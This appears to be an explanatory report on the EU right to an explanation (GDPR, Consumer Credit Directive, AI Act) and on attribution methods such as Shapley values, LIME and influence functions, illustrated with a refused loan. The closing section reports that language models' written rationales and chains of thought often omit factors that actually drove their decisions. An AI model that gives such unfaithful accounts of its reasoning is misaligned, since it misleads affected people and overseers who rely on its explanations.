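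The most important difference from the GDPR is that this right applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the final decision. If a loan officer carefully considered the model's score of 31 and then refused the loan, the applicant might have no right to an explanation under the GDPR but would have one under the directive. The directive also explicitly mentions the effects on the decision, so the bank could not answer with only a general description of its model.

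However, "clear and comprehensible" describes how an explanation should appear to the reader, and Article 18 has no equivalent of the Court's words "actually applied". A court would probably still reject a false explanation, since it would not explain the assessment that took place, but a bank's compliance team might check only that the letter is easy to read. The directive also requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and keep the information they used, which a regulator could compare with the letter. Outside consumer credit, people may be able to use Article 86 of the AI Act, which creates a separate right to an explanation of some decisions.

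### Has the EU changed Article 22?

The EU is considering a change to Article 22 but has not made one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law, including the GDPR. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, according to Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026).

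The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council's negotiators moved back towards the current wording. An April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but clarifies the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. An automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. The bank could then more easily justify refusing loans automatically, but it would still have to explain the refusals.

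A proposed change to Article 12 could matter more for explanations, because it affects requests under Article 15, the article in which the Court found the right to an explanation. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse a request, or charge for it, if someone was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec considered how the proposals would have affected four past disputes. In one, six Uber drivers used their right of access to find out how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose some of this information. The researchers argue that under the Commission's proposal, a company could reply that such drivers only want evidence for an employment dispute.

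The Council's draft of May 2026, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), is narrower. An organisation would have to show that the person making the request had an "abusive intention", for example because they offered to withdraw it in return for some benefit. An applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan, planning to contest the refusal, would be using the right for the purpose the Court of Justice gave it. But the draft also counts requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as abusive, and a bank already in court with the applicant might try to rely on that.

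## What does the EU AI Act require to be transparent, interpretable or explained?

*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg et al., 2026) places the AI Act within the EU's product safety law, which also covers lifts and medical devices. Most of the Act's duties therefore fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. Most of the information it requires goes to the authorities or to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If the bank bought its loan model from a supplier, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The refused applicant is an "affected person", whose only right to an explanation under the Act is in Article 86.

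The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. One example in *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, is credit scoring that could deny someone a loan. According to the overview, the Act is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision.

### Three undefined words

Article 3 of the Act does not define transparency, interpretability or explainability. The European Commission's *Article 3* lists its 68 numbered definitions, and a 2026 amendment added two more about company size. Article 3 does define "instructions for use", as the information a provider gives deployers about a system's purpose and proper use.

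The Act comes closest to defining transparency in Recital 27, which the online commentary *Transparency Obligations* quotes. Under the recital, transparency means developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". It also means telling people when they are dealing with AI, deployers what the system can and cannot do, and affected people about their rights. The recital treats explainability as part of transparency but does not define explainability.

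Recital 27 of the AI Act, like Recital 71 of the GDPR, is not binding, so a supplier's duties depend on the articles. It refers to seven principles, also "non-binding", that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*.

### Records for the authorities

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The current wording, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the documentation to show that the system complies with the Act and to give national authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that assess products before sale) the information they need to check this. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

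According to AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archived copy of the 2024 text, Annex IV requires the documentation to include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and test results. The provider must also describe where the training data came from and how it selected and labelled them. For a model trained on past loans, a regulator could use this file to find out which lenders supplied the data.

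Article 11 does not entitle the bank or the applicant to see the file. A public body that enforces equality law can obtain it from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, if it needs the file for its work. The file might therefore still help an applicant who suspects discrimination.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to provide an appropriate "level of traceability" (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not specify them for a loan model, whereas ETSI recommends recording details such as the time and software version. Article 12 does not require logs to contain the reasons for a score.

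In a doctoral thesis on EU law, Söderlund distinguishes transparency for individuals from transparency for oversight bodies. Articles 11 and 12 mainly serve oversight. They could help a regulator discover that the supplier tested its model badly, but they give the applicant nothing directly.

### What the bank receives

Article 13, headed "Transparency and provision of information to deployers", requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to "interpret a system's output" and use it properly. The supplier must also provide "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances in which it may cause harm.

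Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to *explaining* its output, and give deployers information that lets them *interpret* the output. The Act lists these as separate items, which suggests that its drafters saw a difference between them, but it does not define that difference.

Article 14 requires the supplier to provide the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, such as the bank's loan officers, to "correctly interpret" its output, as appropriate and proportionate. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that this should take into account, for example, the "interpretation tools and methods available". Overseers must also be able to override the system and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The supplier can build the necessary measures into the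 system or identify measures for the bank to put in place.

Hummel and colleagues observe that this is one of the few places where the Act deals with the end user. They studied a system that predicts how long intensive care patients will stay, to help coordinators decide which patients could move to another ward. The hospital is the deployer, but a coordinator has to judge whether a prediction makes sense for a particular patient. Instructions that meet the hospital's legal needs may be of little use in making that judgement.

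The word "correctly" in Article 14 matters for explanations as well as scores. If the supplier's software wrongly lists employment history as a factor that lowered a score, a loan officer who believes this has not correctly interpreted the output, even if the explanation is clear.

### Explainable models or usable instructions?

Readers of Article 13 disagree about whether the supplier must build a model whose outputs it can explain, or mainly write instructions that the bank can use. Nannini reads the Act as mandating explainability as well as transparency in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* describes Article 13 as a requirement to supply instructions that make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers, and treats explainability techniques as one of several engineering practices that can help.

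There are good textual arguments that the Act requires explainability. Article 13(1) covers how the provider designs and develops the system, which a better manual wouldn't change. Article 13(2) covers instructions separately, so Article 13(1) would add little if instructions were enough. According to *Recital 72*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the recital behind Article 13, the design should enable deployers "to understand how the AI system works". Annex IV also requires the provider to assess which technical measures deployers need to help them interpret the output.

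The argument for instructions starts with the wording of Article 13, which says that deployers must be able to interpret the system's *output* but does not say that they must be able to interpret the model. The article requires only "sufficient" transparency, of an "appropriate type and degree". Its items about explaining and interpreting outputs apply only "where applicable", which would be odd if every high-risk system had to provide explanations. Article 14 refers to "available" tools, which likewise seems to allow for systems that have none. Hummel and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of both articles, in which Panigutti and colleagues used the example of an exam-monitoring system without any XAI tools.

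What the Act requires depends largely on whether interpreting a score means knowing the level of risk it indicates or also knowing why the model gave it. Suppose the supplier tells the bank that a quarter of past borrowers with scores near 31 defaulted. A loan officer can then interpret the applicant's score of 31 as a level of risk and use it to decide whether to lend. But the officer cannot tell whether the model gave that score because of the applicant's debts or because of their postcode, and may need the reasons to know when to override the model.

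Article 13(1) links the degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of the same chapter. Under one of these duties, in Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to competent people. Article 13 therefore probably doesn't require an inherently interpretable model or any particular XAI method. However, instructions alone would not be enough if loan officers could not use them to oversee the model properly. The supplier might then have to add feature attributions, counterfactuals or warnings about unusual applications, or use a simpler model.

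The link to Section 3 does not cover the bank's duty to explain decisions to applicants, which is in another chapter, under Article 86. The bank therefore cannot rely on that sentence to demand everything it needs for such an explanation. It would be safer for the bank to require this in its contract with the supplier.

### Transparency as an end and as a means

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, argue that computer scientists and lawmakers want transparency for different reasons, a difference they call the "transparency gap". In their view, explainable AI (XAI) researchers treat transparency as an end in itself, a property of an algorithm that they can study in isolation, while the Act treats it as a means to wider goals, such as accountability and the protection of human rights.

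Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives a user good reasons to accept its output, from an accountable one, which lets people assign blame when the output is wrong. A feature attribution might help a loan officer decide whether to accept a score of 31. If the score was wrong because the supplier used outdated records, the bank would learn more from the documentation and logs. They therefore call the transparency in Articles 13 and 14 "user-empowering" and that in Articles 11 and 12 "compliance-oriented".

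They think computer scientists are wrong to read the Act's requirements as engineering instructions and then complain that these are vague or impossible. They would rather computer scientists ask which design choices help or hinder the Act's aims. This counts against both simple readings of Article 13, because an accurate map of the model's internal layers or a well-written manual could fail to meet the requirement if it did not help the bank use the scores.

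Gyevnar and colleagues analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, and legislators later changed some of the wording they criticised. The proposal said that overseers should "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, which Gyevnar and colleagues considered impossible for black-box models. The final Article 14 says "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", which a supplier can more plausibly achieve. The paper's complaint that the Act does not define "output" still holds. XAI researchers distinguish external outputs, such as a score, from internal ones, such as the weights of individual features. A duty to make the weights interpretable would be much more demanding than one that covered only the score.

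The three also point out that the proposal did not address how explanations affect users, although an incorrect explanation is arguably worse than none. They recommend assessing an XAI tool together with the AI system it explains. A supplier would then have to show that its loan model and the software that explains the scores work properly together.

Their description of XAI is too sweeping. DARPA wanted explanations partly so that users would know when to rely on a system, and Doshi-Velez and Kim valued interpretability for what it helps people check. The description fits Lipton's tests better, since a five-input scorecard passes them whether or not it helps anyone. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that human-centred XAI has long tried to close the gap. A supplier also can't tell from their argument how much transparency is enough, because the goals can conflict. More detail might help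 a court assign blame but make the score harder for a loan officer to use.

### Labels and training data

The transparency duties in Article 50 are about disclosing the use of AI and have little to do with how a model works. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content so that software can detect it. According to the European Commission, deployers must tell people about deepfakes and about systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. Deployers must also disclose when text they publish on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

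If the applicant asks the bank's chatbot about the refusal, Article 50 entitles them to know that it is a chatbot, but not why the bank refused the loan. If a language model writes the refusal letter, the model's provider may have to mark the text in a way that software can read. The bank does not have to state on the letter that AI wrote it, because the visible disclosure is required only for text meant for the public, and the letter is private.

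Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language model behind the chatbot. They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. They must also give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The Act's term for this documentation, in Annex XII, is "transparency information", according to an outline of the law by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024).

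The public summary is a limited form of data provenance. A newspaper could use it to find out whether a developer trained on news articles in general, but not whether one of its own articles influenced a particular answer.

The Act therefore uses "transparency" for at least four duties: designing a system so that deployers can interpret its output, giving them instructions, telling people when they are interacting with AI or seeing AI-generated content, and documenting a general-purpose model for other developers. Article 50 covers the third duty, so a bank could comply with it and still use a credit model that none of its staff can interpret.

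### An explanation for the applicant

Article 86 is the only one of these provisions that gives the applicant a right to an explanation. The deployer must provide it, so the applicant asks the bank, not the supplier. The European Commission's *Article 86* says the bank must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the "main elements" of the decision.

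Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be *solely* automated. Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate after considering an AI system's ranking of CVs along with other evidence. The candidate may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR, and the new consumer credit rules don't apply to jobs, but Article 86 could provide one. The explanation could also cover how much the recruiter relied on the ranking, which an explanation of the model alone would not reveal.

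The right has several limits:

- The system must be on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, and Article 86 excludes those in critical infrastructure. Annex III also leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so a customer whose account the bank froze after a fraud alert may not have this right.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
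- EU or national law can create exceptions.
- Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere.

Because of this last limit, Article 86 may add little for the refused loan applicant, who can already rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. An analysis on AlgoSoc, a website on algorithms and society, welcomes Article 86 but argues that the GDPR right may limit its practical effect.

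Article 86 also does not say how deeply the bank must explain the model. The bank might say that its system estimates the risk of default, that the applicant scored 31, that the cut-off is 40 and that a loan officer followed the recommendation. This covers the AI system's role, and the bank could argue that the low score was the main element of the decision. But the applicant would not know what lowered the score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. The bank's answer would fail that test. If the applicant's debts lowered the score, for example, the applicant couldn't dispute how the system treated them without knowing that they mattered. Article 86 requires "meaningful" explanations, which supports BEUC's reading, especially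 since the Court of Justice interpreted the same word in the GDPR similarly.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them a few days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. National Law Review confirms that the 2027 date applies to credit assessment. The table lists the duties, who owes them and to whom, and which ones apply to the bank and its suppliers now.

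| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | Technical documentation | Not until December 2027 for credit scoring |
| Article 12 | Provider | Those who monitor the system | A system that can log events | Not until December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | Not until December 2027 |
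| Article 14 | Provider | Overseers, through the deployer | The means to interpret output correctly and override it | Not until December 2027 |
| Article 50(1) | Provider | People who interact with the system | Notice that it is AI | Applies |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | Anyone checking content | Machine-readable marks | Applies, including to older systems since 2 December |
| Article 50(3) and (4) | Deployer | People exposed to the system or content | Notice of emotion recognition, deepfakes and some published text | Applies |
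| Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | The public, other developers and authorities | A summary of training content, and documentation | Applies, but models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | In force, but its present effect is doubtful |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*), and the Omnibus did not postpone it. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. A credit applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have postponed the right but did not.

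The bank has another argument, which could protect it for much longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new starting date only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and the article makes no exception for Article 86. Read literally, it would let the bank keep using a model without significant design changes and never owe an explanation under the Act. According to the Omnibus, suppliers can also keep selling more units of the same model after the deadline, so a bank that bought the model in 2029 might benefit too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A court might reject such a broad exemption from an individual right, but until one does, the applicant would be wiser to rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

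Enforcement may also vary between countries. Market surveillance authorities gained their powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice only where member states have set up those authorities.

### Standards and guidelines

Harmonised standards could make Article 13's requirements more specific. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them for the Commission. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The standards are late, and legislators gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In March 2026, Hummel and colleagues described the standards on Articles 9 to 15 as still to come. In July, Data Protection Report expected the postponement to give the standards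 committee time to publish them.

Gyevnar and colleagues expect the standards to favour compliance-oriented transparency over user-empowering transparency, because industry has a lot of influence in standards bodies, which also lack expertise in human rights.

The Commission has made more progress on labels. It has adopted guidelines on Article 50, which explain, among other things, how one organisation can be both provider and deployer, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. There is also a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which another law firm, Cobalt, attributes to the Commission's AI Office. Following the code does not create a presumption of compliance. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can set binding common rules instead.

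The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties to make outputs interpretable. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidance on how these duties fit with other product laws, but no deadline for explaining what "interpret" means. Without a standard or guidelines, a supplier preparing for December 2027 must decide for itself what a loan officer needs to know about a score of 31. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that developers who interpret the Act on their own bear the risk of misreading it.

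## What does attribution show, and what does it leave out?

A supplier that has to help a bank interpret a score, or a bank that has to explain one to an applicant, will often turn to an attribution method. "Attribution" has at least five meanings in work on AI:

- Feature attribution divides an output among the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income and arrears.
- Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples, such as the records of past borrowers, influenced an output.
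- Attribution to a source links a statement to a document that supports it, as when a bank's assistant cites the lending policy.
- Attribution of origin identifies where data or a piece of work came from and who made it.
- In security, attribution means working out who carried out an attack, such as who hid an instruction in a payslip.

Different kinds of attribution are easily confused. *Who Owns the Output?* (Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution as connecting AI-generated content both to the people responsible for it and to the training data behind it, and counts watermarking and explainable AI among the techniques. A watermark can show that a certain system produced a picture, but not which photographs influenced it. The paper also discusses authors' right to claim authorship of their work under Article 6bis of the Berne Convention on copyright. That right doesn't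 depend on how much the work influenced a model, so a photographer can be entitled to a credit for a picture from which a model learned almost nothing.

Finding a text that supports an output is also different from finding a text that influenced it. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) calls the first corroborative and the second contributive. *DataDignity* (2026) has "training data attribution" in its title, but it scores methods by how often the right document is among the ten they retrieve. A high score doesn't show that the document influenced the output, because the model could have learned the same fact from another document.

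In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) compared their influence method with a search for similar wording, using a small language model trained on books. For four generated texts, they removed the training passages that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Removing the passages ranked highest by the influence method hurt the model's predictions of those texts more than removing those with the most similar wording. Similar wording is sometimes a good clue to influence, though. In a test that took less computation, on a model trained on Wikipedia, the passage with the closest wording had more effect than the one their method ranked first.

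### One refusal, three correct attributions

Take a loan model with only two inputs. Let I be 1 if the applicant's income is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Let A be 1 if the applicant has no arrears (overdue payments) and 0 if they have some. The score is

10I + 20A + 30IA

and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 50. The last term rewards people who have both a sufficient income and no arrears. An applicant with a sufficient income and some arrears scores 10, so the bank refuses the loan.

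Many feature attribution methods use Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on how to share the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula for the share of input i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

d is the number of inputs, and S is a group of inputs that does not include i. Σ adds up the results for every such group, including the empty one. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and ! means factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have a reference applicant's values. S ∪ {i} is S with i added, so the second bracket is the change in the score when input i also switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all possible switching orders in which exactly the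 inputs in S come before i. The Shapley value of an input is therefore the average change in the score from switching it, across all possible orders.

The results depend on the reference applicant:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Share of income | Share of arrears | Refused applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient income, some arrears | 0 | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Insufficient income, no arrears | 20 | +25 | −35 | 10 |
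| Sufficient income, no arrears | 60 | 0 | −50 | 10 |

In the top row, both people have arrears, so arrears cannot account for any of the difference between them. In the bottom row, both have a sufficient income, so arrears account for the whole drop of 50.

The figures in the middle row are averages over the two orders in which income and arrears can be switched. Switching income first raises the score from 20 to 60, and switching arrears then lowers it to 10. Switching arrears first lowers the score from 20 to 0, and switching income then raises it to 10. The effect of income is +40 in the first order and +10 in the second, which averages +25. The effect of arrears is −50 in the first order and −20 in the second, which averages −35.

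All three rows are correct. They describe the same model, applicant and refusal, and in each row the two shares add up to the difference between the two scores. But they explain different things. The top row explains why this applicant scored higher than someone with neither advantage, and the bottom row explains why the applicant scored lower than someone the bank would approve. A refused applicant almost certainly wants the bottom row. A bank that used the top row could truthfully write, "Your income counted in your favour, and your arrears made no difference," and the applicant might conclude there was no point in paying off the arrears.

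In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that analysts should treat Shapley values as contrasts of this kind and choose the reference to suit the question. Analysts often compare the applicant with a whole population, which averages over many references. If half of the bank's past applicants matched the top row and half the bottom row, income would get +5 and arrears −25, but neither number would describe the applicant's difference from anyone in that population.

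The same thing happens with real credit data. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, trained a model with ten inputs to predict whether borrowers would fall behind on their loans, and explained its prediction for one borrower who had defaulted. When they compared this borrower with all applicants, or with those who had repaid, monthly income was the most important input. When they compared the borrower with other defaulters, income mattered less than past late payments and the share of available credit in use. The share of credit in use counted for the borrower in one comparison and against them in another.

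### SHAP and LIME

SHAP is a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values. Estimates are often necessary because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each extra input. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs, or about a million groups. One version, TreeSHAP, avoids this problem for models built from decision trees. Another, KernelSHAP, works with any model but usually tries only a sample of the groups, which is one reason two runs can give different results.

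The versions also differ in how they fill in an input that is "missing" from a group, and this can change which inputs get credit. Merrick and Taly invented a moving company's hiring model that recommends every man and no woman, regardless of how well they can lift. In their made-up data, every good lifter is a man. SHAP as first defined fills in missing inputs from people who share the known ones, so knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man. For a man who lifts well, this version therefore gives equal credit to his sex and his lifting, even though the model does not use lifting. KernelSHAP fills in missing inputs from applicants in general and gives all the credit to his sex. An auditor who used the original version could miss that the model bases its recommendations only on sex.

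Merrick and Taly mention speculation that Shapley values might be the only attribution method that satisfies the GDPR. The Court of Justice has since ruled on the right to an explanation without requiring any particular method. Even if the law required Shapley values, the bank would still choose among the three rows of the table.

LIME, another popular method, fits a simple additive formula to the scores of altered applications, with more weight on those closest to the real one. The analyst has to decide how close an altered application must be to count. If the analyst gives equal weight to all four possible applicants in the two-input model, the best-fitting formula adds 25 points for a sufficient income and 35 for having no arrears. If the analyst uses only the real applicant and the two versions that differ from it in one input, the formula adds 10 points for income and 50 for having no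 arrears. Only the second formula correctly predicts that clearing the arrears would add 50 points.

Disagreements like this are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The typical correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. They conclude that every method depends on assumptions, and they want researchers to report these assumptions along with the numbers.

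### Finding a counterfactual

For the refused applicant, the counterfactual explanation is that clearing the arrears would bring approval, because the score would rise from 10 to 60. A program can find this by trying each single change, then each pair of changes, and so on until the score reaches 50. But 30 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations, and inputs such as income can take many values. Larger models therefore need a more efficient search, such as the one Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed.

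A counterfactual gives information that an attribution does not. In the top row of the table, arrears get a share of 0, yet clearing them would reverse the decision. A feature can also get a large share even though changing it alone would not reverse the decision. For example, an applicant with an insufficient income and some arrears scores 0. Their Shapley values are −25 for income and −35 for arrears, compared with an applicant who has neither problem. They might expect to gain 35 points by clearing the arrears, but they would gain only 20 and the bank would still refuse the loan, so their counterfactual has to include a sufficient income as well.

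### Tracing a score to past borrowers

Unlike feature attribution, which takes the trained model as given, training-data attribution is about how the training data shaped the model. The direct way to test a record's influence is to remove it and train the model again, which is called leave-one-out retraining.

Suppose the developer set the weights in the loan model so that each score is the percentage of similar past borrowers who repaid. Ten past borrowers had a sufficient income and some arrears, and one of them repaid, so the applicant scored 10. If the developer removes one of the nine who defaulted, the score rises to 11.1, because one of the remaining nine repaid. If the developer removes the one who repaid, the score falls to 0.

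Retraining is trivial here but impractical for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore adapted a formula from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining:

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The symbols mean the following:

- z is the training record, and t is the case whose result someone wants to explain.
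- θ̂ is the set of parameters (weights) that training produced.
- L is the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model's prediction is for a given record.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The raised T turns the list on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how fast those gradients themselves change, averaged over the training data. H⁻¹ is its inverse, which converts a push on the parameters into the distance they would move.

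The value influence(z, t) estimates how the loss on t would change if the training record z had slightly more weight in training. With n training records, removing z changes the loss on t by about −influence(z, t)/n.

Only the ten similar borrowers affect the applicant's score, so n is 10 and the single parameter θ is the score for their group. Let y be 100 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted, and let the loss be ½(θ − y)². Training sets θ to the average of y, which is 10. The gradient is θ − y, or 10 for a defaulter and −90 for the borrower who repaid, and H is 1. Nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid, so the loss for t can't be calculated. The developer can replace ∇L(t, θ̂) with the rate at which the applicant's score changes with θ, which is 1.

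The influence is then −10 for each defaulter and +90 for the borrower who repaid. Dividing by −10 gives estimated changes of +1 and −9, so the predicted scores are 11 and 1. Retraining gave 11.1 and 0.

A list of the most influential records would therefore start with the one borrower whose record *helped* the applicant. Readers need to know each score's sign as well as its size, and researchers use opposite sign conventions. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means the record supported the prediction, while Lee and colleagues give positive scores to records that made the model's predictions worse.

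Single-record estimates can also badly understate the effect of a group. If the developer removed eight of the nine defaulters, two borrowers would remain, one of whom repaid, and the score would be 50, enough for approval. Adding eight estimates of +1 to the original score predicts 18. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that adding up individual scores can lose the joint effects of training data.

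### Accuracy and cost for language models

The influence formula assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters. This is reasonable for simple models, and Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for one that recognised handwritten digits. The assumption doesn't hold for neural networks, so researchers have to check their estimates.

The usual check on an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data and calculate how closely the method's predicted ranking of the results matches the actual ranking (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*). A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so the same subset can produce different models.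 On the small image classifier that Vary and colleagues studied, this noise was so strong that a perfect method would score less than 0.5 with only one retraining per subset.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed the noise by fixing every random choice. Their method calculates the influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They tested it on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples of instructions and good responses. When they removed a random 1% of these examples, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data.

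Other researchers have confirmed the result on smaller models. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, and measured 0.98 for MAGIC against 0.18 to 0.39 for three methods that need less compute.

MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each output, and Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each one takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a bank, tracing a thousand refusals would take as much computation as several thousand training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by handling many outputs together. On a small language model, the method covered 500 predictions with 100 backward passes through training instead of 500, but the score fell from 0.995 to 0.55.

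These language-model results all come from fine-tuning. When Lee and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, MAGIC scored 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps, but only 0.17 to 0.22 over a full training run, which they could not distinguish from chance. A bank that fine-tuned a language model on its loan files could therefore get good estimates of which files mattered, but not of how the model's original training text affected a loan refusal.

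Even a good estimate applies only to one particular model. When Lee and colleagues changed the random choices or the settings used in training, the rankings of individual pieces of text changed almost completely, but patterns for whole types of data were much more stable. If loan models behave the same way, a bank that retrained its model on the same files could get a different list of influential borrowers for the same refusal. A claim about a whole category of records would be more reliable, and the bank could check it by removing the category and retraining.

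### Why an attribution is not a justification

With the most useful results from both methods, the bank could tell the applicant that arrears account for the whole 50-point difference between their score and that of an applicant it would approve, and that their score is low because nine of ten similar borrowers defaulted. The applicant could accept all of this and still object that the arrears came from a bill they never owed, that ten borrowers are too few to judge anyone by, or that the bank shouldn't disregard a good income because of one late payment. Neither method answers these objections, because feature attribution shows how the inputs account for the difference between two scores, and training-data attribution estimates how the score would change with different records. Neither can show that the bank ought to use those inputs, those records or a cut-off of 50.

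To justify the refusal, the bank must look outside the model for evidence that arrears predict default among its customers, a correct record of this applicant's payments, and a lending policy that the law allows. An attribution identifies what the bank has to defend, and it can also show that a decision is indefensible. KernelSHAP's explanation of the moving company's model, for example, correctly shows that the company recommended the man because of his sex, which is the reason a court would give for striking down the decision.

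## Can a model's own account of its reasoning serve as an explanation?

If someone asks a language model why it refused a loan, it will write a paragraph that reads like a justification, which no attribution method can do. A bank can use that paragraph as an explanation only if it has separate evidence that the stated reasons affected the decision. In experiments, models often leave out factors that affected their decisions, and training has only partly corrected this.

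### How a model writes its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then adds one. It writes a rationale for a decision in the same way, and nothing in this procedure requires the rationale to match the calculation that produced the decision.

If the model writes "refused" and then gives its reasons, those written reasons cannot have influenced the refusal. In a chain of thought, the reasons come first, and the model computes its decision from text that includes them. They can therefore influence the decision, but the model might also have reached it without them.

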